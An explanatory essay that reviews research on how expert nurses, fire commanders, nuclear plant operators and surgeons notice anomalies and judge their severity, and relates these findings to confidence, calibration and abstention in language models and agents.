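# What Research on How Human Experts Notice Anomalies Suggests for Self-Monitoring in Language Models

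## What does it mean to notice that something is wrong, and how has it been studied?

Intensive care staff, firefighters and control room operators often have to notice trouble before anyone tells them about it. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how they do this, largely by interviewing them about real incidents. These people notice anomalies, which are things present or missing in a situation that do not fit what the observer expects. The same ability matters for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because people now give them long tasks without checking each step. A model working alone needs some form of self-monitoring, which means checking its own situation, work and knowledge for signs of error while it acts.

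A case from a neonatal intensive care unit illustrates how an expert notices that something is wrong. An experienced nurse was supervising a trainee who had nearly finished her orientation. As the nurse walked past an incubator, the baby caught her eye. His colour was off, his skin was mottled and his belly looked slightly rounded. His chart showed an unstable temperature, and a heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding. When the nurse asked how he was doing, the trainee said he seemed kind of sleepy. The nurse went straight to a doctor and told him they were in big trouble. The doctor started antibiotics and ordered cultures. The baby was developing sepsis, a body-wide response to infection that can shut down organs.

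The trainee knew that the temperature had dropped at each of four readings, and she had responded by turning up the heat in the incubator.

The experienced nurse made two separate judgments. She judged that what she saw did not fit a baby who was doing well, and a glance was enough because her years on the ward had taught her what to expect. She also judged its severity, meaning how much harm an error or deviation would do if left alone, and considered it high enough to interrupt a doctor. People can make one judgment without the other. The trainee noticed a deviation but treated it as something that turning a dial could fix. Nuclear power plant operators know that equipment faults accumulate between shutdowns, and that the plant is safe to run with them.

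It is hard to say which judgment the trainee got wrong. She thought the baby was cold, which made a low reading unsurprising, though a reading that kept falling perhaps should have surprised her. She may have missed the anomaly, or seen it and underrated it. The experienced nurse's account leaves both possibilities open, and nobody recorded the trainee's version.

### Detecting, identifying, and what there is to monitor

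Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999) define problem detection as the process by which people first start to worry that events are heading somewhere unacceptable and may need action. Identifying the problem means being able to say what it is. The nurse detected a problem when she saw the skin, and the chart and the bleeding heel helped her identify it as sepsis. Detection and identification often happen together, but in one naval exercise everyone noticed an attack and the commander of a cruiser misjudged what kind it was. The commander was expecting a raid by about 40 aircraft. When six contacts appeared some 250 miles out, the commander took them for the lead flight, sent four aircraft to intercept them and prepared for the rest to follow. The rest, more than 30 aircraft, came in on a different bearing, and the cruiser could no longer meet them at a safe range.

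Laboratory research on problem solving tends to leave out detection, because the experimenter gives each participant the problem. Many tests of language models are designed the same way, in that the tester asks a question and checks whether the answer is right. Asking a trainee nurse "what is wrong with this baby?" already gives her a good part of the help she needs, because it tells her that something is wrong.

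People can also monitor different things. The nurse was monitoring the world. A surgeon who is removing a gallbladder through small incisions and stops to consider that the next grasp might perforate it is monitoring an action. Another surgeon told interviewers that the team would take five more minutes to positively identify the cystic duct, which is easy to mistake for another structure in this operation, and would switch to open surgery if they could not. That surgeon was monitoring what the team knew. Self-monitoring covers all of these, and a person or machine that is good at one may not be good at the others.

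### The critical decision method

Much of the evidence on problem detection comes from an interview technique called the critical decision method. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco in a project on fireground commanders for the US Army Research Institute, according to the *Critical Decision Method* page on his website. The technique belongs to a movement that took the name naturalistic decision making in 1989. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) reports that experimental research on decisions tended to give university students carefully defined tasks, while the naturalistic researchers wanted to know how skilled people decide when the stakes are high, time is short and the goals are vague.

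Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, set out the procedure:

1. **The incident.** Interviewer and expert settle on one real event, usually from the previous three months. It should be one in which experience counted, so that someone greener might have been unable to cope. Errors are welcome too.
2. **The account.** The expert tells the story from start to finish and the interviewer tries not to interrupt. This gives an overview, and it establishes the interviewer as a listener and not an interrogator.
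3. **The timeline.** The two go back over the story and put the events in order, with their durations and the information available at each moment. Experts often draw a map as well. The interviewer asks about each shift in how the expert understood the situation and what brought it about.
4. **The decision points.** These are the moments when the expert could have chosen differently. An alternative counts even if the expert never considered it, provided that somebody else, especially somebody less experienced, might have taken it. In the neonatal case, turning up the heat would be one.
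5. **The hypothetical questions.** The interviewer asks about things that did not happen but might have. With wildland firefighters a useful one was what would have followed if they had not acted, because the answer brought out what they had expected the fire to do.

The interviewers follow a guide but no fixed script, and they ask more about what information people used than about why they decided as they did. Analysts then reconstruct the incident from the expert's point of view, check it against the tapes and code each decision point. Klein and MacGregor call this analysis "largely inferential", which is fair, because the analyst has to work out from the expert's account which cues and expectations shaped the decisions.

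### How much weight the interviews can bear

People in such interviews already know how the incident ended. The experienced nurse knew that the baby had sepsis, so she remembered the mottled skin as an early sign. She may not remember other nights when mottled skin turned out to be harmless. Researchers who use the method accept this limitation and treat the accounts as a source of hypotheses rather than as accurate records of what happened.

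There is some evidence that the accounts are at least stable. Militello's 2026 thesis cites work in which interviewees reported their incidents in the same way three and five months after the first interview, and another study in which an independent group of nurses judged the findings accurate and specific. The second result is better evidence that the accounts are accurate, because people can consistently repeat a mistaken account, whereas nurses who had no part in the interviews could recognise the cues from their own work. Neither result shows that a given nurse used a given cue in a given incident.

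Selection may be a bigger problem than memory. An interviewer who looks for incidents in which experience made the difference cannot use them to show that it usually does. Klein, Pliske and colleagues selected 52 incidents because they involved problem detection. A fuller version of the same work drew on a pool of more than 1,000 incidents and eight new interviews, five with wildland firefighters and three with surgeons. The researchers concentrated on cases with subtle cues and did not set out to count anything, so there is no tally of the shifts on which an expert missed a sick baby or raised an alarm over a healthy one.

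Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed 19 neonatal nurses about necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection in which part of a newborn's bowel dies. Each nurse described a time when she suspected the disease and was right. The interviewers then asked for a time when she suspected it and was wrong, and a time when a baby had the disease and she missed the early signs or blamed something else. Asking about errors was a real improvement on collecting only successes, and a step towards counting both.

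Militello divided the incidents into 117 shifts in the nurse's assessment, an average of 3.8 per incident, and counted the cues that nurses mentioned at each of four levels of concern. Nurses mentioned an increase in the baby's girth in 29% of the shifts at the lowest level, 45% and 44% at the two middle levels, but only 19% at the highest, presumably because more obvious signs, such as a discoloured abdomen, had appeared by then. To check the coding, two raters independently coded 24 of the shifts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached about 0.8 for cues and for level of concern, but only 0.5 for what the nurse did.

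These are still counts of what nurses mentioned, in incidents they had picked. Because the interviewers asked for each kind of outcome, the mix of hits and misses reflects their questions, not how often each occurred on the ward. Militello was also surprised to find few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses, who averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care, and the five less experienced ones, who averaged two. She suggests that two years may be long enough to learn the strategies. The study may also have been unable to detect a moderate difference with only five nurses in the comparison group.

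The interviews are good evidence that certain cues and ways of reasoning exist, but much weaker evidence of how often they work. To measure how often they work, researchers need cases where someone other than the expert knows the right answer. A hospital team in Cincinnati built simulated cases from its own interviews with physicians. Expert and novice physicians together recognised sepsis in 19 of 54 runs.

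### Language models and their confidence

A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program uses these next-token probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time.

The model works from its context, which includes the prompt (the user's request and any instructions from the developer) and everything the model has written so far. Anything outside the context can affect the answer only through what the model learned in training. To turn input into output, the model computes long lists of numbers called internal activations. Researchers can record these and train a small classifier on them, for example to predict whether the answer will be correct. The activations sometimes contain information of this kind that the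 written answer lacks.

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. Developers then train it further, rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. This further training shapes how the model responds when it is unsure, so two models with similar knowledge may differ considerably in how readily they express uncertainty.

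An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, and the result of each step goes back into its context. Everything the surgeons and the nurse were watching has a rough counterpart for an agent: a file it opens is part of the world, the commands it has already run are its own actions, and whether it really knows something is still a question about its knowledge.

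Most research on models has studied that last question through confidence, which is an estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. The model may state this estimate, or researchers may read it from the model's internals. Confidence differs from next-token probability because a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris", in which case neither figure is the chance that the answer is right.

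Confidence can be good in two ways. Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that turn out correct, so that of all the answers given at 70%, about 70% should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is then no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Take three imaginary models that each answer the same 100 questions and get 70 right:

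| Model | Confidence it gives | Correct answers | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 | 70 | exact | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 50, 50% on the other 50 | 45 and 25 | exact | 0.74 |
| C | 99% on 70, 90% on the other 30 | 70 and 0 | poor | 1.00 |

Although Model A is perfectly calibrated, its confidence is useless for finding its errors. Someone who knew the right confidence threshold could identify every mistake Model C makes, even though that model is badly overconfident.

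The difference matters once a model can abstain, meaning decline to answer or act, for example by saying "I don't know". A simple rule is to abstain below some level of confidence. With model A, the rule either lets through all 30 errors or blocks every answer. With model B, abstaining below 60% leaves 50 answers, five of them wrong, and withholds 25 correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the severity of the errors. Five errors in 50 would be acceptable in a pub quiz but alarming for drug doses, even though the confidence figures are the same in both cases.

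All these measures are also based on answers to questions that somebody has asked. If someone had asked the trainee nurse whether the baby's temperature was low, she would have said yes with high confidence, and she would have been right. But the baby needed something closer to an unsolicited report from her. For a model, that means telling the user about something important that the task did not require it to mention. A model could score perfectly on calibration and discrimination without ever making such a report.

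## How do experts notice that a situation does not fit?

People can only find a situation surprising if they have expectations about how it should go. Much of what researchers know about where experts get these expectations goes back to interviews with fire commanders. The interviewers were actually trying to learn how people choose between options when they have almost no time.

### Deciding without comparing options

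Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 commanders about 32 incidents that had challenged them: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. The commanders all had at least 12 years of experience, and the average was 23. The researchers used an early form of the critical decision method to divide the incidents into 156 decision points, about five per incident.

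The researchers expected commanders to weigh two options against each other. They considered this a radical guess, because standard theories had people weighing many options, but it was too conservative. At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the usual action for it. At 11 points, the commander had to invent a course of action. Commanders deliberately compared options at only 18 points (just under 12%), eight of which came from a single fire.

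That fire broke out at an oil pumping station in midwinter, when a tank ruptured and the burning oil made a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. The fire companies of six small towns had never seen anything like it. They argued for two days, took a third day off to plan, and needed a week and outside consultants to contain it. "Our heads were like stone," one commander said. They had no sense of what was typical for such a fire, so they couldn't notice anything unusual about it.

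The 81% figure needs some care because the commanders rarely felt that they had decided anything, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves. The team also did not formally check whether two coders would classify the same point the same way.

Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, give the counts from later studies by the same research group, and most of them are a good deal lower:

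| Who made the decisions | Decision points | Share made by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Urban fire commanders, original study | 156 | 80% |
| Urban fire commanders, second study, experts | 48 | 58% |
| Urban fire commanders, second study, novices | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in their first days of training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

Some of the drop comes from what the researchers counted. The original figure includes trivial decisions, whereas the second fire study covered only non-routine ones. The coders also classed a decision as analytical if they saw any sign that the person had contrasted two options, even briefly. They agreed with each other on 87% to 94% of these later codings. Experienced people seem to settle hard cases by recognition about half the time or a little more. The gap between expert and novice fire commanders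 could easily be chance because there were so few decision points.

### What comes with recognising a situation

Klein's group called its explanation the recognition-primed decision model. When people recognise a situation as typical, they call to mind the goals they can realistically reach, the cues that deserve attention, the usual action, and a set of expectancies. An expectancy is a specific prediction of what should happen next if their understanding of the situation is right. If there is time, they imagine carrying out the usual action, adjust it if they foresee a problem, and move on to the next most typical action if no adjustment works.

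One commander arrived at a four-storey apartment building and saw no smoke at the front. In the basement he found flames climbing a laundry chute, and he recognised a vertical fire that had only just started. His goal was to put it out, and the cue that mattered was how far it had climbed. The usual action was to attack from above, so he sent crews with hoses to the first and second floors. He expected them to get above the fire, but they reported that it had already passed them. He returned to the front of the building and saw smoke coming from under the eaves. He pictured the fire reaching the fourth floor and spreading along the corridor towards the street. His goal changed to getting people out, and he called for more crews. The front stairs, which he had not needed to think about before, became the main escape route.

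In the model, a person whose expectancy is violated gathers more information and reassesses what kind of situation this is. For this to work, the expectancy has to be specific. A commander could go on believing "this is a small fire" despite a lot of bad news, but would learn within minutes whether "my crews will be above it on the second floor" was true.

A sense of what is typical also lets people notice a mismatch they cannot explain. A captain led a crew into a house fire and turned a hose on flames in a first-floor room, but the water had less effect than it should have. The room was also unusually hot and quiet, which he could tell because he habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open. He did not know what was happening, but he ordered his men out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire was in the basement, where it heated the room above but was quiet and out of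 the hose's reach.

The captain attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think that heat, noise and the effect of water went together in the house fires he knew, but not in this one. He had detected a problem without identifying it. He described the incident ten years later, and the report contains two versions of it. In one, the crew got out before the floor gave way. In the other, the captain was still inside, looking for a man he wrongly believed was missing, and escaped through a window. Both versions contain the same cues, which is somewhat reassuring.

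The commanders' sense of what was typical did not depend much on remembering particular fires. They had attended so many that separate ones had merged in memory. The interviewers asked specifically about earlier incidents but found only three that had played a part. In one, a commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back.

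The fireground study provides good evidence that experts recognise situations, but weaker evidence about how they notice that they have misidentified one. The researchers recorded a mismatch as the trigger at only three of the 156 decision points.

### Cowan's threshold and the reply to it

The main candidate explanation of noticing itself at the time came from management research. Cowan proposed in 1986 that small gaps between how things are and how a person wants them to be build up until they pass a threshold. The person then notices them and decides whether they are a problem. Cowan developed this from earlier theory, without studying actual incidents.

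*Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* suggests that managers sense a problem only once the gap between what is and what should be grows past some threshold. For example, an organisation that loses 15% of its staff each year may not seem to have a problem if that rate is normal for the kind of workers it employs.

The psychologist Lee Roy Beach, in a chapter of the volume by Klein and colleagues, states a closely related rule for deciding whether a plan is still on course. Each conflict between where the plan is heading and what the person wants is a violation. Write *v* = 1 if a violation is present and 0 if it is not, and let *w* be its importance. The person reconsiders the plan when

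*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ > *T*

where *T* is the person's threshold. Applied to problem detection, the rule suggests a simple account of expertise, in which experts attach better weights to the cues or have a better threshold. But it starts from a list of violations that somebody has already spotted.

Klein, Pliske and colleagues made this objection in the fuller version of their problem-detection work. They reviewed incidents from nurses, weather forecasters, naval officers, fire commanders, engineers and others, and concluded that the hard part is often seeing that there is a discrepancy at all. They thought the trainee in the sepsis case could probably have told mottled skin from healthy skin, but had no other idea of what might be happening to the baby. Laboratory experiments on inattentional blindness give some support to part of this, since people busy with a task miss unexpected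 things directly in front of them.

Klein, Pliske and colleagues also disagreed with Cowan's view that the gap is between what people observe and what they want. They thought it was mostly between what people observe and what they expect. For example, the accumulated faults in a nuclear plant are unwelcome but do not surprise the operators, whereas the captain at the house fire noticed the quiet because it was unexpected, not because it was unwelcome in itself.

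The researchers linked this to their data/frame theory. A frame is the explanation a person currently uses to make sense of the data. According to *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, it may be a story, a map, an organisational diagram or a script. The frame determines what counts as data, and new data can change the frame. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007) lists six things people do with frames: look for one, elaborate it, question it, preserve it by explaining away what does not fit, compare it with another, and replace it. In these terms, problem detection is the moment when a person begins to question the frame.

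Klein, Pliske and colleagues report that none of their cases fitted an accumulation of discrepancies. This is limited evidence against Cowan, because they concentrated on subtle cues and so were likely to find few cases in which many signs accumulated. They also acknowledge that in some incidents several anomalies together triggered the concern. The objection about how people spot a discrepancy in the first place is stronger, because it does not depend on which cases they selected.

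### Patterns and trends

One of their incidents can be described either way. A nurse caring for a boy born at 25 or 26 weeks noticed fine tremors on one side of his body. She told the charge nurse she thought he was having seizures, but the doctors disagreed. The next night the tremors were stronger and more frequent, and his blood oxygen fell with each one. He was also thrusting his tongue, so gently that it looked like sucking, but babies that premature do not normally have a sucking reflex. On the third night she persuaded a doctor to order tests, which showed a severe bleed.

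Any one of these signs might have had a harmless explanation, but seizures explained all of them, and that seems to have mattered more than the number of signs. The doctor's experience looks like Cowan's model, with evidence building up over three nights until it was enough. The nurse became suspicious at the first tremors, and this probably affected what she looked for on the second night. Both accounts may be right, each about a different person. The nurse had also spent far more time with the baby, so the difference may not be one of skill.

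Trends are harder to see than levels because they require earlier readings as well as the current one. Suppose two hypothetical babies both have a latest temperature of 36.5°C. One has been at 36.5 all night. The other's last four readings were 37.2, 37.1, 36.9 and 36.5, with each drop twice the previous one. An alarm set at 36.0 would not sound for either baby, but if the pattern continues, the second baby's next reading will be 35.7.

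Klein, Pliske and colleagues found that rates of change, and changes in those rates, mattered in many of the incidents they studied. They suggest that Cowan's account works best where something simply moves from an expected state to an unexpected one. A slow decline is especially easy to miss, because each symptom seems harmless on its own.

A wildland firefighter described setting "an egg timer in my mind" when things were going more slowly than expected, allowing a little longer, and withdrawing if conditions kept getting worse. This turns a vague unease into an expectation that conditions will stop getting worse within a set time.

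### Events that fail to happen

A missing-event cue is an expected event that fails to occur and so signals that something is wrong. For example, fire commanders watch for white smoke when their crews put water on a fire, because it is a sign that the water is turning to steam. At a fire in a plastics factory, the commander expected white smoke within 30 to 60 seconds. When none had appeared after about 30 seconds, he began to worry that he did not know where the fire was. It was burning further inside. At an apartment fire, another commander waited several minutes for white smoke, but his crew had not reached the fire. Steel doors blocked the way on the third floor, and the crew had gone to fetch tools without telling him. Because the same cue had different causes in the two fires, neither commander could have known from the cue alone what to do next.

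A missing event can also be a reason to worry less. During the 1991 Gulf War, the commander of a US cruiser received a report that the Iraqis had fired an Exocet, an anti-ship missile, in his general direction. He prepared his crew to defend the ship. Then he noticed that none of the other ships in the area had reported a missile, although all of them should have detected it. He decided that the report was probably false, which it was, so he turned most of his attention to other things but kept his defences ready.

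Silence from other ships is evidence against a missile only if they would be expected to report a real one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three ships were near enough to detect a real missile and that each had an 80% chance of reporting it within a minute. If the ships acted independently, the chance of hearing nothing from any of them in that minute would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or less than 1%. Silence would be almost certain if there were no missile, so it would be strong evidence that there wasn't one. A commander could not have drawn this conclusion without knowing what the other ships could detect and how quickly they passed on warnings. The evidence would also have been much weaker if a single radio fault could have silenced all three ships, so it was sensible to keep the defences ready.

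Cowan's account does not easily explain this case. The silence did not conflict with what the commander wanted, and he could notice it only because he knew what a real missile would have set off on the other ships.

### Instruments and stance

Experts also have expectations about their instruments. A nurse received an unusually large newborn who had been with her mother for almost two hours, an hour longer than normal. The baby was pale and sweating a little, and she shook when she moved. She seemed to have low blood sugar, which is more common in large babies. A quick test with a chemical strip put her blood sugar between 45 and 90, and only a reading below 45 counted as critical.

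The nurse did not believe it. She repeated the test several times and wondered whether the strips were faulty, or whether she had left the blood on too briefly or rinsed it off with hot water instead of cold. When someone from the laboratory happened to come to the unit, she asked for a proper blood test, which gave a result of 25.

She was right, although she had explained away the evidence against her view, as people do in fixation. In her favour, she had specific reasons to doubt the strip, based on how such tests go wrong, and she looked for a measurement without those faults. Repeating the strip test could have corrected a slip in one test, but not a fault in the whole batch. Still, if the laboratory result had been 70, the same behaviour would have looked like stubbornness, and she might never have told an interviewer about it.

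Her suspicion also came partly from her stance, meaning how actively she was looking for trouble as she worked. Skilled weather forecasters start work by looking for the "problem of the day", the unsettled part of the weather that could develop in more than one way. At first the only sign may be that pressure and temperature readings are varying a lot. Less skilled forecasters tend to go straight to a best estimate. Both might issue the same forecast in the morning, but the skilled forecaster has also decided where it is most likely to fail and will be watching there.

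Klein, Pliske and colleagues judged that nurses were vigilant in half of the neonatal incidents they reviewed, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how often nurses are vigilant on ordinary shifts. The interviews with forecasters also cannot separate the effect of searching for trouble from the effect of skill, because the people who searched for trouble were also the better forecasters. More suspicion is not always better, because someone who is suspicious enough will overreact to every fluctuation.

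### Does a person have to suspect a problem in order to see one?

The reply to Cowan has an obvious difficulty. If some anomalies are visible only to a person who already suspects a problem, it is unclear how the suspicion could start. Klein, Pliske and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves and trace it to the philosopher Harald Höffding, who wrote in 1889 about how people can recognise something before they know what it is.

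They answer that in subtle cases neither comes first, because noticing the cue and seeing the situation differently may be the same act. That may describe the experience well, but it is a weak explanation. If the two are one event, saying that a nurse noticed the skin because she was ready to see the baby differently explains nothing unless someone can show that she was ready beforehand. Without that evidence, her readiness is inferred only from whether she noticed, so the explanation would fit either outcome.

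Much of the puzzle disappears if we separate remembering an explanation from believing it applies now. The experienced nurse knew from earlier cases what sepsis looked like, so this baby's skin could look wrong to her before she suspected sepsis, just as people can recognise a friend in a crowd without expecting to meet one. The skin made her think of illness, which gave her a reason to look at the chart and the heel. Only these later cues depended on suspicion, so the account is not circular.

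The captain in the house fire fits the reply less well. It had never occurred to him that the real fire was in the basement, so he had no better explanation ready. He noticed the mismatch because his frame was an ordinary house fire, and the predictions that followed from it failed. Klein, Pliske and colleagues say only that people *often* need to be prepared to see the situation differently, and the qualification matters because a person can detect an anomaly with only the wrong frame, if that frame is precise enough.

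*Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making* offers a model that avoids the circularity by putting recognition first. A separate process then judges whether the problem is worth more thought, checks what recognition produced and corrects it. This fits the cruiser commander, who prepared his crew and only then noticed that nobody else was reporting a missile, but it seems less like the experience of the nurse who was stopped by a glance at an incubator.

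### What evidence could decide between the two accounts?

Experts often describe noticing as sudden, but this does not favour either account. On Cowan's account, concern builds until it crosses a threshold, which would also look sudden to an observer. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to measure concern at each step, before anyone raises an alarm.

Sieck and colleagues used a procedure that could be adapted for language models. They gave six expert and six novice US Army officers, all specialists in information operations, 11 to 17 short reports based on peacekeeping in Bosnia. The officers read the reports one at a time and commented as they went. In one scenario, an unresolved sewage problem in a refugee camp led to cholera, which people leaving the camp carried to another. Other reports were noise, but all the officers looked for connections even among those. Over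 the three years of the project, which included further experiments, experts were much more likely than others to ask good questions about evidence that did not fit. This supports a link between expertise and questioning a frame, but the groups were small, and the result does not show that experts spotted the anomalies sooner.

The two accounts predict different results when minor anomalies come before a conclusive one. If discrepancies simply add up, the minor ones bring the person closer to the threshold, so the conclusive one should have at least as much effect as it would alone. Klein, Pliske and colleagues predict that it should have less effect, because each minor anomaly that a person explains away strengthens commitment to the frame.

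An experimenter could give one group four weak anomalies followed by a strong one, and another group four neutral reports followed by the same strong anomaly. If the first group responded less to the strong anomaly, simple addition would be wrong. A defender of Cowan could reply that a discrepancy loses weight when a person explains it away, but that would concede most of the argument, because the frame would then determine how much each discrepancy counts. The experimenter could also test simple addition by shuffling the reports, since a sum is the same in any order.

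To test the other side of the dispute, researchers need an independent measure of readiness. They could first show trainee nurses photographs and ask which babies have mottled skin. They could then teach some trainees about sepsis, have all of them care for a simulated baby, and record who mentions the skin without being asked. If every trainee can identify mottled skin in the photographs but mainly those who learned about sepsis mention it later, the others could see the mottling but lacked an explanation for it. The lesson might also make trainees more suspicious in general, so another group should get only a warning to watch for trouble.

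*The Question of Questioning* (Lehman, 2024) addresses part of this problem with seven studies of how people question their frames. They include experiments on whether counterfactual thinking, or imagining how things could have been otherwise, encourages people to do so. One factor in Lehman's model is whether people have an alternative explanation available. The reply to Cowan depends heavily on that factor, and researchers cannot vary it in interviews about past incidents.

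## How do experts judge how much a deviation matters?

At any moment, some part or instrument in a nuclear power plant is missing, broken, working imperfectly or under repair, according to Su and Yurcik's *A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks* (2005). Operators therefore notice more deviations than they can sensibly act on, and must decide which ones could lead to harm.

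### Known faults and new ones

Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant*, studied operators during normal running at two plants with different control rooms. Roth explains in *Finishing the Interface Design* that both plants were Canadian and that the team observed and interviewed the operators. The team found that much changed on the panel even on a normal day. The hard part of monitoring was working out which changes were worth pursuing, rather than staying alert for a rare one, as people often assume.

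The alarms were of limited help with this because the same alarm might appear when a component had failed and when a crew was repairing it. So operators learned in advance what should look wrong by talking to the previous shift, reading the logs and walking through the plant. They also set up their own indicators and alarms and left themselves reminders. An operator who knows that an alarm is on because a crew is working on a pump also expects it to stop when the crew finishes.

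Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001) followed this up in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, observing 11 operators for about 88 hours in a newer, computer-based control room. The operators used many of the same strategies but carried them out differently, so the strategies were probably not just a way of coping with old dials. However, all of these observations were made during normal running, so they are little help in estimating how often an operator dismisses a fault that matters.

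Known faults bring two dangers. People may blame a known fault for every new symptom, which can hide a second, worse fault. A known fault can also be harmless only while something else keeps working. If one of a plant's two pumps is out for repair, the plant can safely run on the other, but a slight vibration in that pump now deserves more attention than it did before, because there is no spare.

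Misleading instruments make it harder to judge how much a deviation matters. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Command and Control* describes a reactor leak in which water escaped through a stuck-open relief valve into a tank. The tank had been 52% full, but its gauge now showed −9% because the inflow had raised the pressure from about 20 pounds per square inch to more than 260, which pushed down the gauge's float. The operators took about three hours to realise that the reactor was losing coolant. They then stopped the leak within ten minutes, after about 16,570 gallons had escaped.

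A level reading below empty is obviously false, but it can still be informative if somebody asks what could have produced it. In this case the leak itself caused the reading, although it would have been natural to blame a broken gauge.

### How much room is left, and how fast it is shrinking

The margin of safety is how much worse a situation can get before people can no longer prevent serious harm. In 1938 James Gibson and Laurence Crooks called a similar idea the "field of safe travel." A driver can leave that field without hitting anything, just as a rising wind can put a firefighter in much greater danger even when no flames are nearby.

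For wildland firefighters, the margin is mostly time. Crews choose safety zones in advance, such as burned ground, roads or clearings, where the fire has nothing to burn. The wildland commanders interviewed about problem detection had recently had to retreat to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew needs 12 minutes to walk to its safety zone, and that the fire is 600 metres from the path and advancing at 20 metres a minute. The fire will reach the path in 30 minutes, so the crew has a margin of 18 minutes. If the wind doubles the fire's speed while it is still 600 metres away, it will reach the path in 15 minutes, and the margin falls to three.

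Experts pay attention to a deviation's trajectory, meaning the direction and speed of change. The difference between a safe and an unsafe trajectory is usually clear by the end, but by then it may be too late to act. Experts therefore have to project the trend forward while the two still look much alike.

The firefighter who set a time limit, an "egg timer" in his mind, did not have to decide again every minute whether conditions were bad enough to leave. This helps because each minute's change may be too small to justify leaving. It works only if the limit runs out before the escape route closes. The firefighter also has to consider what could go wrong in the retreat itself, since a crew that moves to a safe area may find that it has lost radio contact.

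Senior commanders often have to judge the margin from other people's reports. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, studied 17 of them as they coordinated thousands of firefighters during a large forest fire. They could seldom rely on what they saw themselves. When a fire moves fast, a report that was accurate when sent may overstate the margin by the time a commander reads it.

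### Steps that cannot be undone

A deviation also matters more when the next step is irreversible. A surgeon removing a gallbladder through small incisions who cannot identify the anatomy can convert to open surgery, making a large incision to see and handle the tissue directly. Surgeons convert fairly rarely; at one hospital, they did so in 70 of 1,193 gallbladder removals (about 6%) between 2002 and 2009.

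Uncertainty about which duct is which is harmless while the surgeon is only looking, but dangerous when the surgeon is about to cut, because a cut can't be undone. The surgeon who allowed five more minutes to identify the cystic duct treated the uncertainty this way, letting the team keep looking but not cut until it knew.

Dominguez, Flach and colleagues (1996), in *Using Videotaped Cases to Elicit Perceptual Expertise in Laparoscopic Surgery*, interviewed 20 surgeons using video of a difficult gallbladder removal. The staff surgeons, who were the experts, chose to switch to open surgery less often than the residents, saw meaningful cues more often, and made more specific predictions about the patient's disease. All the surgeons said, to varying extents, that it was important to monitor whether events had gone beyond their personal comfort boundary.

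A personal boundary should depend on the person. If a resident is more likely than a staff surgeon to injure the duct by continuing, the same picture on the screen is more serious for the resident, who may be right to convert when the staff surgeon would be wrong to. The difference between the groups therefore does not necessarily mean that experts worry less or that residents are too cautious. The residents may also have been less sure what they were looking at, or may have been willing to convert at a lower level of risk. A single case cannot separate these explanations or show which group decides better overall, and people watching a video do not face the consequences of their decisions.

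Converting to open surgery also has drawbacks. It leaves a larger wound, which the surgeon cannot undo. And because surgeons now do fewer open operations, they get less practice at them, so converting is no longer as safe as it once was. A surgeon trained today might reasonably tolerate a little more difficulty before converting than one trained when open surgery was routine.

### What else the deviation could affect

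Okoli, Watt and colleagues (2016), in *The role of expertise in dynamic risk assessment*, studied how fire commanders judge risk while an incident is still changing. They interviewed 16 commanders, six in the UK and ten in Nigeria, with an average of 18.5 years of experience. In a critical decision interview lasting 1 to 2.5 hours, each described a memorable fire that had challenged their expertise. The 16 incidents yielded 65 decision points.

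The UK fire service has a rule for how much risk to take. Firefighters will take some risk to save lives that can be saved, a little risk to save property that can be saved, and no risk for lives or property already lost. The rule ranks what is at stake, but a commander still has to decide how much risk "some" and "a little" allow at a particular building.

Several of the commanders' decisions depended on what else a fire, or their own response to it, might affect. One Nigerian commander was fighting a school fire large enough to call for a main jet, a big hose that delivers a lot of water. He told his crew to use a smaller, high-pressure hose because they had seen cracks in the walls, and the main jet could have made a collapse more likely. The cracks mattered because they ruled out the obvious way of putting out the fire, but they might have mattered little if the crew had been about to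 leave. At a petrol storage fire, a UK commander told a less experienced officer to ask for 15 extra pumps instead of 12 because of how far the fire could spread.

Commanders can also reduce the severity of a problem without learning more about it. One fastened a main jet to a wall so that it kept spraying water while the crew moved to a safe distance. He no longer had to choose between protecting the crew and fighting the fire.

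Okoli and colleagues sorted the decision points by how closely the commanders had followed standard procedure:

| Kind of decision | What the commander did | Share of 65 decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed the usual rule or procedure | 24.6% |
| Adaptive | Adjusted the procedure to the situation | 63.1% |
| Creative | Improvised, or went against the procedure | 12.3% |

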